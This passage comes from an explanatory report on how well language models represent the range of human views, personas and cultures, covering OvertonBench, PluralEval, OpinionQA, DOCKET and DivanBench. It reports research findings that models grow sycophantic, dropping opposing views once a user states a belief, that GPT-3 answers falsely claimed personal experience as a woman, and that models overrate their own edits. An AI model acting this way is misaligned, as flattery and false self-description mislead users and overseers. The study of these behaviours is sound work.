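Some groups contain only one person, and these affect the unweighted score a lot. The question on gay conversion therapy produced 13 groups. Two contained 82 per cent of the participants, so the other eleven had about one person each. Three models satisfied just the two large groups and scored 0.15. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.38, only because it satisfied about three more people. The unweighted score is meant to protect minority views, but with 60 participants per question it can't distinguish a minority view from one person's unusual voting record.

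### What a low score means

OvertonBench measures whether people feel mostly represented by a model's answer, and a passing mention of their view may earn a rating of only 2 or 3. The finding that models cover 39 per cent of views therefore doesn't mean that their answers never mention the other 61 per cent.

The project page for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* gives the example of a question about carbon emissions, on which 49 people wanted strict rules, 3 wanted regulation balanced against its economic impact, and 8 wanted companies left alone. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and satisfied the 49, while the one from Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and satisfied the 3. A compromise is itself a single position, and people on either side of it may not find their own views represented.

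An answer that sets out all three positions fairly might get a middling rating from everyone, because each reader would reject the views described in two thirds of it. A one-sided answer that fully satisfied a single group would then score higher. So a score of 1 may be impossible for any single answer of readable length. It would help to know what a skilled human writer would score, but OvertonBench has no such comparison.

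Lowering the threshold can only raise the scores, so the figure of "39 per cent of views" also depends partly on where Poole-Dayan and colleagues set it. When they repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0, the top three models stayed the same, though the full ranking shifted somewhat. This check compared only the models' rankings.

The views also come from one country. A sample from Switzerland or Japan would probably divide differently on guns, and a model's score there could be higher or lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe the scores as situated measures that will need updating as public debate changes.

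For newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the participants' ratings on the political questions. This method reproduced the human ranking fairly well but overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok-4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, both behind o4-mini at 0.36. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models. At least on this estimate, newer 2025 models were not steadily improving at covering political views.

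### Coverage and validity

A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a measure of validity. If $\mathcal{O}_H$ is the set of views that people support and $\mathcal{O}_M$ is the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\mathcal{O}_M\cap\mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|\mathcal{O}_M\cap\mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}.$$

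Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people hold. Suppose the city's residents hold three positions on car-free streets. A model that lists those three and three invented ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. A model that gives only the most popular position has a coverage of 0.33 and a validity of 1. The council needs to know validity as well as coverage, because an invented position wastes its time and may make a fringe idea look like part of the debate.

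OvertonBench measures only coverage. Its participants rate whether an answer represents their own view, but no one checks whether anyone holds the other views in the answer.

Validity is harder to measure fairly, because a model loses points for any view it lists that is missing from the reference set. A random sample of 60 people has a 55 per cent chance of missing a view held by one person in a hundred. If the sample misses the view, a model that correctly includes it is marked down for inventing it. The council would face the same problem if it checked a model's list against one public meeting.

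Both measures also require someone to decide when two statements express the same view. If paraphrases count separately, a model can word one view four ways and appear to have covered four views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing duplicates before scoring.

### Other ways to measure the range

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from Reddit instead of a survey. It uses about 1,200 threads from forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. Its method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single claims, merges claims that make the same point, and has a model judge whether an answer expresses each one. PluralEval reports recall, which corresponds to coverage, and precision, which corresponds to validity.

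Their main finding is that coverage falls once the user reveals a belief, because the models leave out opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For the council, this means a resident who writes "As a cyclist, I'm all for this. What do people think?" may get a narrower list of views than one who just asks the question. Stating a belief also makes judgements of popularity less accurate. GPT-4.1 correctly identified which of two opinions had more support in a thread 77.4 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt, but 71.2 per cent of the time when the prompt included a belief.

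In the published peer review, reviewers raised some good objections to the paper. One noted that the test of suppressed views pooled several answers to each question, although a user normally sees one. Another wanted evidence that people would perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would have to know all the crowd's views to judge this, which is hard to arrange. They also reported that the model judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 pairs, and that its errors were mostly lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. The absolute scores are therefore probably a little too high. PluralEval gains natural discussion by using Reddit, but Reddit users are not a cross-section of any public.

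To present a range of views, a model has to recognise when two passages express different ones. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o expanded each opinion into five arguments in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model reads several of these arguments run together and counts the distinct opinions. QwQ-32B, the best of twelve models, counted correctly 36.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 29.2 per cent. On the inputs that every model got wrong, 71.5 per cent of the answers were too high. In one case, eight passages expressed four opinions, and four of the passages were variations on the claim that schools enforce conformity in ways that harm pupils' mental health.

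A model that makes this mistake when it writes could list four versions of one position as if they were the full range of views. This is only a plausible link, because PERSPECTRA doesn't test writing.

People gave the same number of views as Kialo only 44 per cent of the time, and their average error was slightly larger than that of the two best models. When matching an argument to the opinion behind it, people scored 90.6 per cent and the best model scored 85.4 per cent. Models usually found the right side of the debate but confused neighbouring claims, such as "trophy hunting helps conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities", and it is not obvious that these should count as two views. Every coverage score depends on how the views are divided, and people disagreed with Kialo's count more than half the time, so another careful person might have divided them differently.

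Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measure coverage without dividing responses into views. They convert each human and model response into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A human response counts as covered if some model response lies within a set distance of it. In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. This covers three of the four human responses, so the model's coverage is 0.75. Two of its three suggestions lie close to something a person wrote, so its "in-boundary rate", which corresponds to validity, is 0.67.

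They also measured how well a second group of people covers the first, a comparison that OvertonBench lacks. On uses for everyday objects, the second group covered 89 per cent of the first group's responses, while five open models averaged 35 per cent. In Harry Potter fan fiction, the figures were 89 and 47 per cent. Over 94 per cent of what the models wrote fell within the human range. The models' responses were valid but mostly typical, and the models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses.

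Making the models' word choice more random raised coverage of object uses from 21 to 50 per cent and lowered the in-boundary rate from 97 to 92 per cent. So these models could produce a much wider range of responses with a modest loss of validity. The models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and the tasks were creative, so these figures can't be applied to political opinions. People writing fan fiction also have a reason to be unusual that people answering a council survey don't have.

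Prompting can widen the range even more. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) grouped the topics that human book reviewers raise and checked how many of these groups appeared anywhere in a large set of generated reviews. When prompted to adopt many different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the topic groups. This test is much easier than OvertonBench because it counts topics rather than views and pools many reviews. But the result suggests that a model can produce far more of the range than it puts into one answer.

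### Does post-training narrow the range?

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer. Many researchers suspect that this stage narrows the range of views a model presents. Nie and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences concentrated a model's survey answers on a few options and made its outputs less diverse across tasks. Sorensen and colleagues argued in 2024 that current alignment methods may be fundamentally limited as a way to achieve pluralism.

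Lake, Choi and Durrett offered a different explanation the same year in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They found that much of the apparent loss occurred because post-trained models dropped irrelevant and unhelpful content and used one longer answer to cover information that the base model had spread over several replies.

Suppose the council puts its question to a base model a thousand times and gets a thousand short replies, some supporting each of the three positions. The post-trained version gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer describes all three. Comparing the replies with each other will show that diversity collapsed, even though every reader now sees more positions. The model lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

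Both accounts can be true. Lake and colleagues measured Overton pluralism on yes-or-no questions, where an answer needs only two sides to be complete. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such questions are unrealistic, and their own questions on political topics produced between 3 and 19 groups. If post-training puts the range of views into one answer, the OvertonBench results suggest that this answer still leaves most groups feeling unrepresented. OvertonBench tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether the base models would have done better.

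The finding that models drop opposing views when the user states a belief is harder to explain if they have simply learned to write fuller answers. Mundada and colleagues attribute this sycophancy to preference training, which seems likely, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. One of their reviewers suggested testing this directly by comparing open models before and after that training.

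### Training models to cover more

If post-training rewards shape how many views an answer contains, a different reward should change that number. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tried this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

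Their small models first learned a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary. The model then wrote a group of answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Each answer's reward was the sum of three scores: up to 1.5 points for coverage (the share of reference views it matched), up to 0.3 for uniqueness (the share of its listed perspectives that were distinct from each other), and up to 0.2 for correct format.

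A simple similarity measure let several listed perspectives match the same reference view, often because they all repeated words from the question. Fu and colleagues masked those words and allowed each reference view only one match. Without this procedure, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

The uniqueness term kept models from scoring better just by giving longer lists, which have more chances to match something. Answers kept growing during training without the term, but their length levelled off when it was included.

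The trained models did very well on new questions from the same dataset. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 21.0 before training and 47.2 after it, without any instruction to present several views. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 39.2 even with such an instruction. But the dataset's reference views were machine-generated and then reviewed by humans, and the trained models, unlike GPT-5.4, had practised on thousands of examples from it.

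Fu and colleagues also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, which is a better test because its views come from people and the models had not trained on them. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the original model with an explicit instruction. GPT-5.4 with the same kind of instruction scored 0.441. These scores come from a model judge and an adjusted benchmark, so they can't be compared with the human ratings above. The training transferred to this test and brought a small model almost level with a much larger one. But neither model scored far above 0.4, which suggests that learning to list more perspectives solves only part of the problem.

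The reward also has no term for validity, so it does not penalize a perspective that matches no reference view, as long as that perspective differs from the others on the list. A model trained this way could give the council all three positions that residents hold, along with several that sound reasonable but that no one in the city supports.

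## Can a model speak accurately for a person or group it is told to represent?

The council's third task was to answer the question about car-free streets as a resident with limited mobility would. A model needs steering to do this, which means anything that moves its answers from its default towards those of a chosen person or group. The easiest method is a persona, a prompt that describes who the model should answer as. It can be a single label ("a wheelchair user") or a page of biography. Training the model further on answers from members of the group takes more work.

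Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three prompts for making a model answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats. The first shows the model an earlier survey question about party membership with "Democrat" as the answer, the second supplies a short self-description, and the third tells the model to pretend to be a Democrat.

To test whether steering worked, researchers ask the steered model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real members of the group. Because members disagree, researchers need the model's whole distribution of answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes two main ways to get it: reading the probability the model assigns to each answer option, and asking the model to state the percentages. Researchers can also sample many answers. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable,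 since a model that correctly states how a group's answers are split may still give the same answer every time it answers the question itself.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked its US survey panel, and the answers of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. When the models weren't told to represent a group, every model's answers were further from overall US opinion than those of any of the 60 groups. On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers match each other on climate change.

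Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, but didn't represent even liberals well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less closely, scoring 0.721 and 0.683. It typically put over 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas liberals disagree with one another.

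Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to represent 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, and counted only the best of the three prompts for each question. Even with this generous scoring, most models improved only modestly, and they still represented some groups better than others.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does the same across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The researchers tested one Anthropic model. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it how someone from China or Russia would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

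The model could be much less accurate on individual questions than on average. About 31 per cent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent when asked to answer as a Russian. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent of Russians.

To see whether steering has helped, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after steering:

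$$\text{gain} = D(\text{default},\ \text{group}) - D(\text{steered},\ \text{group}).$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. A positive result means the model moved closer to the group. If we only distinguish "unacceptable" from all other answers, the Russian example gives about $0.30 - 0.43 = -0.13$. The prompt moved the model in the right direction but so far past the target that it ended up less accurate than before.

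Later models show a similar pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that eight models' answers were closest to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and further from opinion in countries such as Myanmar and Egypt. Asking in the local language brought answers closer to local opinion in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had found that their model's answers were closer to American than to Russian opinion even when the questions were in Russian. The two findings are compatible, because an answer can move towards Russian opinion and still be nearer to American opinion.

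### When a model matches the public but not its groups

A common choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, mentioned earlier in connection with drivers and non-drivers. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible answers $y$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The sum is halved because moving probability from one answer to another changes the probability of both, so each move is counted twice.

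In that example, each group made up half the city, and the model swapped their rates of support. The distance for drivers is $\frac{1}{2}(|0.2-0.8|+|0.8-0.2|)=0.6$, and it is the same for non-drivers. The distance for the whole city is 0 because the two errors cancel.

| | Real share in favour | Model's share | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Non-drivers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
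| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A company's claim that its model "matches public opinion" may be true of the population as a whole but false of every group in it, because different sets of group opinions can add up to the same total. A claim that a model speaks for wheelchair users therefore needs a comparison with wheelchair users' own opinions, preferably with the number of people surveyed, since a small sample may be a poor guide to the group.

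A model's predictions can also be a small distance from a group's actual answers and still omit a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup whose members choose three answers at rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody chooses the third answer, when one member in ten does.

Total variation also ignores the order of answers. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always outputs "a fair amount" and one that always outputs "not at all" are both at a distance of 1 from the group. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which counts both how much probability has to move to match the group's answers and how far along the scale it has to move.

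### Caricature and flattening

The model that answered as a Russian exaggerated how much Russians differ from Americans, about 31 per cent of whom also say "unacceptable". This error is often called caricature. The model also understated how much Russians disagree among themselves, which is an example of flattening, the loss of real variation within a group or between groups.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated respondents preserve differences between countries. They used four open models, six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and a 50-item personality test in three countries. They generated 300 respondents for each country and method. They then calculated how far countries' answers were, on average, from the all-country mean, and divided this by the same figure for real people. A result of 100 per cent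 means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Lower values indicate that the differences are flattened, and higher values that they are exaggerated into caricature.

The size of the differences between countries depended heavily on the persona. When the prompt gave only the country where the respondent was born and lives, the differences came out at 184 to 501 per cent of their real size. Profiles expanded from one-line personas gave 44 to 99 per cent. The most detailed personas, which combined demographic, personality, belief and lifestyle attributes, gave only 14 to 59 per cent. Models seem to give a person's country too much weight when the prompt includes nothing else, and too little when it includes a long biography.

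However, the method drew those attributes without regard to country, so a simulated Kenyan's biography might be no more typical of Kenya than of Germany. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening.

The detailed personas usually had the best scores on conventional measures, which compare each simulated country with the real one. These measures barely reflect whether a model has preserved the differences between countries, because models' other errors are so large. When Chae and colleagues gave every country in the real World Values Survey data the same average answers, erasing all national differences, the resulting error was only 9.3 per cent as large as a typical model's. On the personality test, it was 2.3 per cent.

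The new measure is also incomplete, since it captures the size of differences between groups but not their direction. The model in the table above would score 100 per cent, because its two groups are exactly as far apart as the real ones. Anyone checking a simulated population therefore needs to measure each group's error as well as the differences between groups.

### Training on a group's answers

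The best results come from training models on survey data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions with the answers of different US groups. The researchers trained models to predict each group's full distribution of answers, not just its most popular one. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers on OpinionQA, whose questions were not in the training data.

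| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best persona prompt | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

With a persona prompt, Llama-2-7B did hardly better than if it had given every answer equal probability. Training cut the error of these three models by 32 to 39 per cent. The last row shows the error between the survey and a random resample of its own respondents, and no model could be expected to do much better than that. Training removed a little under half of the error above that level.

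The gains were similar for all 22 groups in the training data and extended to groups not in it, such as people aged 18 to 29. They also carried over to a survey by a different organisation.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the group label or just getting better at predicting Americans in general. They told it to answer as people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of real people at every level. Real groups with similar education give similar answers. Unlike the untrained model, the trained model reproduced this pattern, even though its training covered only two of the six levels. This is good evidence that the model got better at predicting individual groups, not just the average.

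The study by Suh and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that simulated respondents can be useful, but it covers only multiple-choice questions in the United States. It leaves open how well the method works for combinations of identities, such as shopkeepers with limited mobility. Suh and colleagues intend the method for pilot tests, for instance to decide which groups a survey should sample more heavily, not to replace the people surveyed.

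### From survey answers to arguments

The council presumably wants to know what residents with limited mobility would argue, as well as which box they would tick. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict people's arguments in US federal rulemaking, where agencies publish proposed rules and invite public comments. The benchmark covers 558 rulemakings. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-5, wrote comments, and a model judge compared these with what real commenters wrote.

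Without extra help, between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a claim by at least one real commenter. A much larger share of their writing styles and ways of framing an argument, between 65 and 82 per cent, matched ones that people had used.

Spangher and colleagues also gave the models seven personas, such as an industry representative or an affected individual. GPT-5's pooled comments then covered 60.4 per cent of the real claims, up from 37.8 per cent, but the share of its claims that matched a real one rose only from 18.1 to 20.3 per cent. The extra coverage came mostly from the models writing more, since most produced three to six times as many claims with personas.

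The models left out material that matters to anyone who wants to hear from an affected group. Only 5.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4 per cent of people's claims. Arguments from experience made up 0.8 per cent of its claims and 5.8 per cent of people's. Procedure was the subject of 60.3 per cent of its claims, compared with 15.7 per cent of people's.

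Most models also agreed with labour unions least often. When GPT-4o-mini addressed the same point as a real commenter, it agreed with government commenters 68 per cent of the time and with unions 38 per cent of the time. GPT-5's agreement ranged from 61 per cent with unions to 68 per cent with industry, which suggests that the skew is smaller in stronger models. Real commenters agreed with each other 75 per cent of the time, though they too tended to agree less with unions.

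These results may understate what current models can do, since GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort. A claim that matches nothing in the record may also be a good one that nobody thought to submit. It would then be useful advice to an agency, even though no union had said it.

### The ideological Turing test

Another way to judge a description of a group is to show it to the group's members. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human. To pass, you have to state your opponents' position so well that they take you for one of them.

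Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people in the UK on opposite sides of three disputes (veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit). Each wrote three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing which side the writer was on. An argument written by an opponent passed if people who held the position agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with arguments written by their own side.

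By this standard, about 54 per cent of the arguments passed on vaccines, 65 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism. The comparison with the side's own arguments was essential. Under a fixed standard, which required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32 per cent of vegans' arguments for *not* being vegan passed. But non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.5 out of 7 on average, so the low pass rate was due more to non-vegans' lukewarm ratings than to vegans misunderstanding them.

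*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* tested whether people could detect impostors, instead of measuring agreement. Democrats and Republicans wrote 100-word statements explaining why they belonged to one party or the other, and some pretended to belong to the opposing party. According to Experimental History's post of the same name, 746 other partisans each judged whether 16 statements were real or fake, with a bonus for getting more right. Each side could imitate the other convincingly.

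All these writers were human. Experiments with models come close to the test but don't run it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people tried to tell whether a human or a model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* reports that an imitation of politicians can seem more genuine than the politicians. But voters were judging whether the answers sounded authentic, and only the politician or the politician's record can show whether they were accurate. Participants in OvertonBench did rate whether answers represented their own views, but nobody had told the models to speak for them.

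A proper test for the council would be to have a model write the case that residents with limited mobility would make, mix it with cases written by such residents, and ask others in the group to rate them all without knowing which one the model wrote. Even then, a pass would be weak evidence if the model's statement was bland. Almost anyone can agree with "I want to get home safely", but it gives the council no information about taxis or kerbs. It would help to ask raters what is missing as well as whether they agree, especially since the models in DOCKET were much better at style than at substance.

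### Speaking for people who have not been asked

Some people object that nobody should speak for a group without asking it, however accurate the portrait is. Better tests could address their concern about error, but not their concern about who has the authority to speak for the group. Residents can dismiss a representative who misstates their interests, and a representative can consult them when the council offers a compromise. A model has no such mandate, and even if it correctly predicts what residents would accept, they have not agreed to it.

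When a model simulates someone in the first person, it also falsely claims to have personal experience. Aoyagui and colleagues asked people and models whether various situations were sexist, and some of GPT-3's answers cited personal experience and described the writer as a woman. A reader could have mistaken such an answer for a woman's testimony. The newer models in the study were more likely to acknowledge that they were AI systems.

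Defenders of simulation reply that it can provide a first draft for members of the group to check. This answers much of the objection if members can reject the draft, and it fits the pilot tests that Suh and colleagues have in mind. For example, a simulated resident might ask about taxi access, and the council could then put that question to real residents.

The model can't check its own output. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had models rewrite partisan news so that readers on the other side would be more receptive. The rewrites could succeed if they addressed the ideological framing and didn't just soften the language, but the models consistently overestimated how effective their edits were. The study concludes that models can generate candidate rewrites but people still have to evaluate them.

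Drafts can also influence the people who check them. If they resemble GPT-5-mini's comments, they will propose amendments and rarely reject the plan, so residents who want the plan withdrawn would start by editing a compromise they didn't write. Asking residents an open question before showing them a draft would reduce this risk.

Officials who read a model's argument for the opposing side may also miss the benefit of making that argument themselves. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people argued for their own side or the opposing side of divisive issues. Arguing for the opposing side reduced their hostility towards opponents on the issue and shifted their own stance.

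Simulation is most tempting for groups that are hard to reach, but models may also be least accurate about these groups. All nine models in OpinionQA represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that almost none of the workers who supplied the human feedback were over 65. A council that can't find such residents to survey will also struggle to find any to check the model's draft.

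## Can models reason within different cultures?

Some residents the council wants to hear from follow conversational rules that its officials may not know. Suppose an official offers an Iranian café owner help moving his outdoor tables, and the owner says he couldn't possibly put the council to that trouble. He may mean it, or he may be observing taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual politeness, in which people refuse an offer before accepting it and expect the other side to insist. An official who takes him at his word will give the help to someone else, even if he wanted it.

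Research on "cultural understanding" in language models covers at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. A model may know facts about a culture, such as what taarof is. Its answers to survey questions may match those of people in a particular country. It may also be able to apply a culture's norms to a new situation, which is what the official needs.

### Knowing a custom and knowing when it applies

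Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, introduced a benchmark, DivanBench, that separates the first ability from the third. Its 315 questions cover 81 Persian customs and superstitions, and come in three kinds:

- 100 questions ask for facts, such as which fruit belongs on the table on Yalda night (the pomegranate).
- 162 questions form pairs. In one version, an elderly aunt enters a family gathering and the younger people stand up. In the other, they greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to say each time whether they followed Persian tradition.
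- 53 questions describe a situation and ask for the reason behind it. A mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, for example, because traditional medicine classes melon as a "cold" food.

The seven open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, averaged 76.7 per cent on the factual questions and 55.4 per cent on the situations. Both kinds of question have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that models memorise facts about customs without learning the social logic behind them. The comparison is rough because the factual questions also cover history and geography, and no one matched each situation to a factual question about the same custom. The melon question also partly tests factual knowledge, since a model can't work out the answer without knowing how melon is classed.

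The pairs are better evidence, because both versions are about the same custom. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column averages the other two, so a model that always says yes would score 50.

| Model | Accepts correct behaviour | Rejects violations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 84 | 43 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 92 | 31 | 61.5 |
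| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 48 | 61 |
| Dorna2-8B | 91 | 30 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 84 | 19 | 51.5 |
| Aya-8B | 57 | 38 | 47.5 |

Six of the seven models accepted correct behaviour more readily than they rejected violations. Qwen2-7B answered yes to almost everything and could barely distinguish correct behaviour from violations, so its high score in the first column is not good evidence of knowledge.

Dorna2 is Llama 3.1 with further training on Persian text. That training raised acceptance from 63 to 91 per cent and cut rejection from 73 to 30, while the score on facts fell from 80 to 73. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts mostly mention traditions with approval, so the model learned to approve of anything that mentions one. They did not test this explanation. They wrote the questions from their own experience of Iranian life and did not measure whether other Iranians would give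 the same answers. The models are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

DivanBench has no separate score for taarof, but *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 450 role-play scenarios. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee whether they want some, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee offers the CEO a special tea from the employee's own culture, and the CEO should accept because refusing could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

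The five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, behaved correctly in 34 to 42 per cent of the scenarios that called for taarof and 76 to 93 per cent of those that didn't. In the scenarios that called for it, native Persian speakers scored 81.8 per cent, heritage speakers 60.0 and non-Iranians 42.3, with only eleven people in each group. So the models did about as well as outsiders who respond as they usually would and are right when that happens to suit the situation.

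The models in DivanBench also relied on a habit of agreeing. In both benchmarks, the models would have looked competent if they had been tested only on cases where their habit gave the right answer. General measures of politeness also miss the problem. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. For example, if an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", a warm thank-you is polite, but the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

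Even answers about plain facts can be hard to score. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models answer cultural questions better when the knowledge exists in English. However, on 108 questions based on Japanese sources, an exact-match rule marked 79 of GPT-5's answers wrong. Many of these apparent errors came from how Japanese words were translated or spelled in the Latin alphabet.

### Whose survey answers do models match?

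Researchers studying the second ability usually give models a questionnaire that people in many countries have answered. A common choice is Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which places countries on six scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers then score the model on the same scales and look for the country with the closest scores.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) did this with eight models and six countries. Five models, including GPT-5, were closest to the United States. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were furthest from China. Llama 3.1, an American model, was close to Iran. Yet its 8-billion-parameter version answered only 53 per cent of DivanBench's situations correctly, so a model can evidently match a country's average values and still get many of its customs wrong.

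*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in eleven languages. Naming a country in the prompt moved answers towards that country's values to some extent, but all the models, wherever they came from, still generally leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

A model's answers may differ considerably from those of even the closest country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A model that gives middling answers to everything will still be closest to some country, even if it has learned nothing specific about that country.

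A more serious problem is that models' answers may be too unstable to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the options could therefore make a model's answers appear to match a different country's.

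The number of options also mattered. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose whose lives to save and concluded that it valued people differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for eleven countries with a four-point scale and also found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking vanished. The ranking therefore depended on forcing a choice, but the model may still be biased, since training may have taught it that "no preference" is the safe reply.

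The researchers also told models to answer as people from a given country would. With one prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. These ratios probably exaggerate how badly the models did, because a country's answers are averages over many people, and one Nigerian's answers would also be further from the Nigerian average than that average is from Japan's. The results on questionnaire layout don't have this weakness, and they give good reason to distrust any claim about a model's "nearest country" based on a single version of the questionnaire.

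### Which country comes to mind?

Another approach lets the model choose which country to discuss and records its choice. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) put 1,320 questions to eight models in 24 languages. The models were asked, for example, what values shape family life "in region/place", and were told to choose the place themselves. A model judge then extracted the places that each answer mentioned.

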